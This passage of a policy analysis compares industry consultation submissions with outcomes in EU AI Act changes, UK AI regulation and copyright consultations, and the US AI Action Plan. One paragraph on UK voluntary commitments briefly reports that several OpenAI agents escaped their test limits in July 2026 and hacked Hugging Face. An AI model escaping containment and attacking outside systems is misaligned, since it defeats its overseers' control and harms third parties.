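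| Reject the Omnibus | Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl | Refused |
| Act against AI-generated sexual images of children and of people who have not consented | Civil society groups; respondents to the 2025 high-risk consultation | Met by a ban |

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's summary, confirms the wider legal basis for correcting bias and the AI Office's larger enforcement role. The January analysis covers only the Commission's proposal, so the registration rules need to be checked separately against Article 49(2) of the amended Act.

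Legislators added the ban on sexual images to the Commission's proposal, reversing the direction the code had taken. In the first draft of the code, the drafters asked how to treat such images, and in the second they put them on the optional list. Civil society groups protested in an open letter that the third draft left measures against child abuse material voluntary. A year later, legislators completely banned systems that generate sexual images, for small developers as well as large ones. Institutional filtering helps explain why this demand succeeded, because a ban on generating a defined kind of image is easy to write as an enforceable rule. Public feeling probably helped too, and no large company had an obvious reason to oppose the ban openly.

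Industry and its critics disagree about the delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules, but both expect it to allow more time for changing the Act. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), published that February, argued that removing the time pressure would let legislators examine whether the Act works and where to improve it, and listed the changes the association still wanted. A month earlier, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl had warned that a delay would give companies more time to weaken the Act. The first high-risk rules are not due until December 2027, so companies have time to ask for another amendment before they have to comply.

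## Comparing submissions with outcomes in the UK and in the US AI Action Plan

The drafters of the EU code changed it from version to version, so an analyst could look for the requests behind each change. In the UK and US consultations covered here, the government had announced its preferred direction before anyone replied. A firm that asks for what officials already intend to do will look successful even if its preference attainment, the distance the text moved towards the firm's position, is zero. An analyst can therefore learn the most from requests that departed from the announced direction.

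### The 2023 white paper on AI regulation

In March 2023 the UK government proposed to regulate AI without a new law, at least at first. Existing regulators, such as those for medicines and competition, would apply five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, to AI in their own fields. A central team in government would monitor risks and keep the regulators consistent.

The consultation ran for 12 weeks and asked 33 questions. According to the UK government's formal response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), officials received 409 written answers and kept 359 after removing duplicates, blanks and spam. The largest group, with 132 answers, combined companies, business associations and trade unions. Small and medium-sized firms sent another 37, individuals 63 and regulators 23. Officials also heard from 364 people at roundtables, workshops and meetings.

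The government did not break down the answers by type of respondent, so its response does not show whether developers and charities wanted different things. The minister wrote in the foreword that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all supported the approach. Only Microsoft is among the 207 published names, but that list leaves out everyone who answered by email. The other three may have emailed their answers or given their support outside the consultation.

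The seven industry roundtables give the best view of what businesses wanted, and participants disagreed. Some wanted legal responsibility to fall earlier in an AI system's life, which would put more of it on developers. Others warned that this would severely limit open-source developers, who cannot foresee every use of their code. Participants also disagreed on whether licences for foundation models would encourage responsible work or entrench the largest companies. Some wanted a new AI regulator or a clear lead regulator, which the government had not proposed.

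| Subject | Written answers | Decision in February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Central team to monitor risks and coordinate regulators | Nearly all in favour | Already being set up |
| Legal duty on regulators to have regard to the principles | Most in favour | Postponed, as the white paper had planned |
| Shared pool of AI experts for regulators | Majority in favour | Replaced by £10 million for regulators' own skills and tools |
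| Adding human rights to the principles | Many in favour | Refused, because existing law already binds regulators |
| Ways to contest AI decisions or get redress | Over half called them inadequate | No new route |
| Computing power as a guide to which models need rules | Half called it inadequate | Kept, in combination with tests of capability |
| Separate rules for foundation models | Many thought they might be needed | Case made for binding duties later |

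On most of these subjects, the outcome was closer to the white paper than to the answers. The government accepted majority views that supported its plan and mostly postponed or refused those that went beyond it. The shared pool of experts was an exception, because the government had proposed it and a majority backed it, but officials dropped it after regulators said they needed skills specific to their fields.

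The largest change concerned developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The government now argued that existing rules were unlikely to cover these companies in a way that sufficiently reduced the risks, and that a small number of them should eventually face binding duties. It presented this as a response to "repeated calls" in the consultation, but counting answers would not have predicted which duties it considered. When the consultation asked how to improve the allocation of legal responsibility, only "a couple" of respondents, which the government defined as two, suggested measures such as licences or approval before release. Officials still listed both measures among the options they were exploring.

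Events outside the consultation probably mattered more. ChatGPT had made general-purpose models a public issue, OpenAI had publicly called for licences, and the government had hosted an international AI safety summit that November. *High hopes but little movement for public sector AI use regulation*, Sanchez-Graells's commentary on the response, found "very little movement" from the original proposals. This is consistent with the new argument for binding duties, because the government set no date for them and said it would legislate only when confident that doing so was right.

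The UK still relied on voluntary commitments in September 2026. Several OpenAI agents had escaped their test limits in July and hacked Hugging Face. The chair of the science committee wrote to the minister for AI to ask whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Later that month, the minister told another committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

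By then, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had found the gap that officials described in 2024. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), called the law "patchy and confused" and said that large developers had far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. Google has asked governments for much the same division of responsibility that the committee criticised. A reader could therefore have predicted the outcome from Google DeepMind's reported support for the white paper, but the white paper alone would have been enough.

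### Four options on copyright

The second UK consultation, on the use of copyrighted works to train AI, ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. A developer who copies works in the UK for commercial training generally needs a licence. UK law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, but only for non-commercial research. The government offered four options and said it preferred the last.

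The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) gave the results of the online survey in December 2025. Three months later, the government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gave new figures that also included preferences officials could identify in emails.

| Option | Online survey only | Including emails |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Leave the law as it is | 7% | 10% |
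| 1. Strengthen copyright and require licences in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| 2. Allow data mining for any purpose, with no opt-out | 0.5% | Lowest support; no figure given |
| 3. Allow data mining unless the rights holder opts out, with transparency measures | 3% | 3% |

The government received 11,520 responses, and about 80 officials read them without using AI. More than 3,000 were based on templates that organisations had circulated, which the government described as just under a third of the total. The templates do not explain the result, because even if they made up a full third of the responses and all chose option 1, roughly 70% of the remaining responses would still favour it.

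The percentages are a poor guide to the technology industry's views, however, because individual creators and the creative industries sent most of the responses. Most technology respondents, including AI developers, favoured option 3 or option 2. The totals therefore show almost no support for an exception, although reading only the developers' responses would suggest that almost everybody wanted one.

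Developers were also divided over option 3, the government's preferred option. Google supported a modified version of it alongside a separate exception for research. It pointed to robots.txt, a file that specifies which parts of a website automated crawlers may visit, as a way for rights holders to opt out. Some members of the trade association techUK called option 3 the "minimum bar necessary" to keep the UK competitive.

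OpenAI and Anthropic supported option 2, the broad exception. OpenAI objected that under option 3 each new training run could require another legal check for works whose owners had opted out since the last one. Developers agreed on wanting an exception, but several expected so many owners to opt out under option 3 that it would have little effect. The Startup Coalition, which represents start-ups, argued that any option other than option 2 would favour the "tech giants" over its members.

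Rights holders were more united, but their preferred option, "strengthen copyright", has a misleading name. Many who chose it thought the law already gave them the rights they needed. They wanted developers to disclose which works they had used, because an author who doesn't know that a company copied a book cannot demand payment or sue. The Publishers Association and the Financial Times were among those who wanted to keep the existing rules and enforce them better. Some groups also wanted UK copyright law to cover models trained abroad but sold in the UK.

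### What each side got from the copyright consultation

In March 2026 the government announced that it no longer preferred an exception with an opt-out, but it did not choose another option.

| Request | Main supporters | Position in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exception with an opt-out | Google, with changes; some techUK members | No longer preferred |
| Broad exception with no opt-out | OpenAI, Anthropic, Startup Coalition | Not taken forward "at this time" |
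| Keep the existing rules on training | Most of the creative industries | Met for now |
| Legal duty to disclose training material | Creative industries | Not granted; officials will develop best practice first |
| High-level, industry-led transparency | Technology companies | Close to the outcome |
| UK copyright law for models trained abroad | Some rights holders | Not adopted; left to the courts |
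| Narrower exceptions, for example for research | Research bodies, some developers | Under study |

Rights holders won the main dispute, over the copyright exception in option 3, but the outcome on disclosure was worse for them than the government's original proposal. The government had attached transparency measures to option 3, and when it dropped that option, it also put off deciding whether to legislate for transparency.

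The percentages overstate developers' losses. Large AI firms told the government that they train their foundation models outside the UK, usually in the United States, so a British exception would have changed little for the models they already sell. A rule applying UK copyright law to those models could have hurt them far more. Officials rejected it for now because developers might withdraw products or release them late in the UK, which would harm the British businesses that build on them. This concern is reasonable, and it also matches the interests of the largest developers. But the consultation had not proposed such a rule, so its absence is weak evidence that developers influenced the outcome.

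The law on models trained abroad now depends on *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a case about an image generator. The High Court held that a model trained elsewhere could in principle infringe UK copyright, but only if it contained a copy of a protected work, which Getty had not shown. Getty has taken the case to the Court of Appeal, but *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, argues that the ruling will leave some of those questions open.

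### Why the government changed its mind on copyright

The UK government's reasons included the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and rapid change in AI and in other countries' laws. Its *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* put no monetary value on the costs or benefits of any option.

Parliament also put pressure on the government by using a data bill to debate AI and copyright while the consultation was open. The two Houses eventually reached a compromise that required the government to publish a report and an economic assessment by 18 March 2026. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* (2026), the government had already acknowledged that it had been wrong to state a preference.

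The responses therefore coincided with a campaign in Parliament, and the published record is not enough to separate their effects. The timing suggests that the number of responses alone was not enough to change the policy. Officials had all the responses by February 2025, but the government took another year to formally abandon the option. Creative organisations had also sent identical or very similar comments on copyright in response to the 2023 white paper, and the government still chose an opt-out as its preferred option the following year.

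Ministers probably found the change easier because option 3 lacked support from the developers it was meant to benefit. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all defended it, ministers would at least have had powerful allies. Instead, several developers told them that it might achieve little. These reservations helped to defeat the most favourable option for developers that the government was willing to propose. The developers may have made a mistake, or they may have valued a British exception less than they claimed.

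The government had still not settled its position in the autumn of 2026. In its February 2024 response to the white paper consultation, it had promised to explore ways of giving rights holders greater transparency. In August 2026 it replied to Phelan's *Protect creators' rights*, a petition for compulsory disclosure, that it was reviewing how creators can control their work, including best practice on transparency, before deciding whether to legislate. In October, after a reorganisation of departments, a committee chair had to write to ask which minister was responsible for AI and copyright (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

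Analysts could study individual firms more closely using written evidence to parliamentary committees, which normally publish it under the sender's name. A House of Lords committee held its own inquiry into AI and copyright, so an analyst could compare what a developer told that committee with the passages of the developer's consultation response that the government quotes. Any difference would be easier to interpret than most, because both texts concern the same proposal and the committee had not put forward a preferred option for developers to react to.

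### What the White House had decided before the 2025 comments

The White House released its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, on 23 July 2025, four months after comments closed. Many of its more than 90 proposed actions resemble requests from large companies, but the administration already held many of those positions before the companies submitted their comments.

Executive Order 14179, which President Trump signed on 23 January 2025, set the direction for the AI Action Plan. It made American dominance in AI official policy, ordered agencies to review and where possible undo actions taken under the previous administration's AI order, and required the plan within 180 days. It also called for AI systems free from "ideological bias", which explains the plan's instruction to NIST on diversity, equity and inclusion better than any company's submission does.

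Other decisions had also narrowed what was left to decide. On 20 January the president had declared a national energy emergency, ordered a review of export controls and revoked the previous AI order. The table lists these earlier positions between the companies' requests and the plan.

| Subject | Main requests | Position before comments closed | Plan of July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State AI laws | OpenAI and Google: federal law should override state laws on advanced models | Order 14179 dealt only with federal policy | No override; agencies should consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds |
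| Copyright and training data | OpenAI and Google: protect training as fair use. Meta: declare it so by order | None announced | Nothing |
| Chip exports | OpenAI: remove country caps. Anthropic: tighten limits | Review under way; caps due to apply from May | Stronger enforcement, and export of complete American AI packages to allies |
| Open models | Meta: no export controls. IBM: support for open models | Published model weights already exempt from export controls | Encouragement; developers decide whether to release |
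| Energy and data centres | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI: faster permits and more power | Energy emergency declared | Faster permits, federal land and a stronger grid |
| Tests of advanced models | OpenAI: voluntary. Anthropic: compulsory if evidence shows critical risks | Previous AI order revoked; future of the AI Safety Institute uncertain | Government evaluations in partnership with developers; no compulsory tests |

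The US plan matches company submissions most closely on energy and open models, but these matches are the weakest evidence of influence. The administration wanted more power stations and fewer environmental reviews before any AI company responded to the consultation, and export rules already did not restrict openly published models. The companies may have supplied useful detail about which permits caused delays, but they did not need to persuade the administration of the aim. The White House did not adopt Anthropic's more demanding request for a national target for extra power capacity.

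Timing can show that a company's apparent success did not result from its submission. In a smaller example, OpenAI asked for faster FedRAMP security approvals, and on 24 March 2025, nine days after comments closed, the agency in charge announced an overhaul meant to speed them up. Officials could hardly have designed it in that time, so they must have been working on it before OpenAI's submission arrived.

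### Requests that went beyond existing US policy

Copyright was the clearest failure for the developers. Three of the largest had asked for help, but the plan included nothing on training data. The president sided with them in his launch speech, arguing that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article or book their models learn from. His speech did not change the law, though, and dozens of copyright cases were already before American courts. Leaving the issue out of the plan let the White House avoid a fight with publishers and record companies while judges decided.

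The companies got part of what they wanted on state laws. The plan tied some federal money to a state's regulatory climate but accepted that states could pass "prudent" laws. An executive plan could not have done much more without Congress. Three weeks before the plan came out, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

The White House returned to the subject in December 2025 with an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An analyst who stopped in July would have missed this and recorded a partial success instead of a larger one. Analysts should therefore choose an end date before scoring, and report it.

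Companies disagreed about chips, so some firm was bound to look influential. In May 2025, two months before the plan, the administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule with the country caps. This met OpenAI's request on the caps and ended the system that Anthropic wanted to tighten. In the plan, the White House took a stricter line on enforcement, including work on ways to verify where advanced chips are located, which was closer to Anthropic's concern about smuggling. But just before publishing the plan, the administration had said it would allow sales to China of the H20 chip, which Anthropic had asked it to control.

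In its public reaction to the plan, Anthropic said that many of the recommendations reflected its submission, but it criticised the decision on the H20. Like the trade associations that welcomed the EU Omnibus, it had a reason to present the government's text as partly its own work.

The most likely cases of influence are two modest requests from Anthropic that did not follow from the January order. One was to preserve the AI Safety Institute. This request had some significance because the vice-president had told a Paris summit in February that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. The administration kept the institute, renamed it CAISI and gave it a central role in the plan's evaluations of national security risks. Other companies also wanted a federal partner for testing, so Anthropic's submission was at most one cause among several. OpenAI's preference for voluntary cooperation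 was closer to the final arrangement than Anthropic's conditional support for compulsory tests.

Anthropic's other request was to add questions about AI to Census Bureau surveys. In the plan, the White House told the statistical agencies to study how AI affects the labour market using data they already collected. This serves the purpose of the request but leaves out the new survey questions. It also required little of the administration and placed no duty on companies, so even if Anthropic did cause it, its influence was small.

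### Similar numbers, different results

The UK received 11,520 responses and the US 10,068, so volume alone cannot explain why only the UK government abandoned its preferred approach. One difference was the form of the question. British respondents chose between four named options, and only 3% supported the government's preferred one, an embarrassing figure that anyone could quote. The White House asked an open question about how to strengthen American AI, so people who objected to that aim had no option to select, and officials had no comparable figure to explain.

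The British government also needed Parliament to change copyright law, and members of both Houses could use the consultation responses against it. The White House could publish a plan without anyone's approval, but its allies needed Congress to override state laws, and the Senate stopped them.

Government and industry were also more closely aligned in the US. American developers and the White House both wanted faster construction and lighter federal rules, whereas the UK government sought a compromise between two sectors and satisfied neither. Industry positions therefore predicted the American outcome well on subjects where the government already agreed with them, and poorly on copyright, where it had made no commitment. In the UK, even the government's announced direction on the opt-out turned out to be a poor predictor of the outcome.

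The UK's planned consultation on digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a person's voice or face, could be a better test. In its March report, the government said it would consider a new legal right but did not choose a model for it, so respondents would have less of an official preference to support or oppose. The consultation was due in the summer of 2026, but in October the committee chair was still asking when it would begin.
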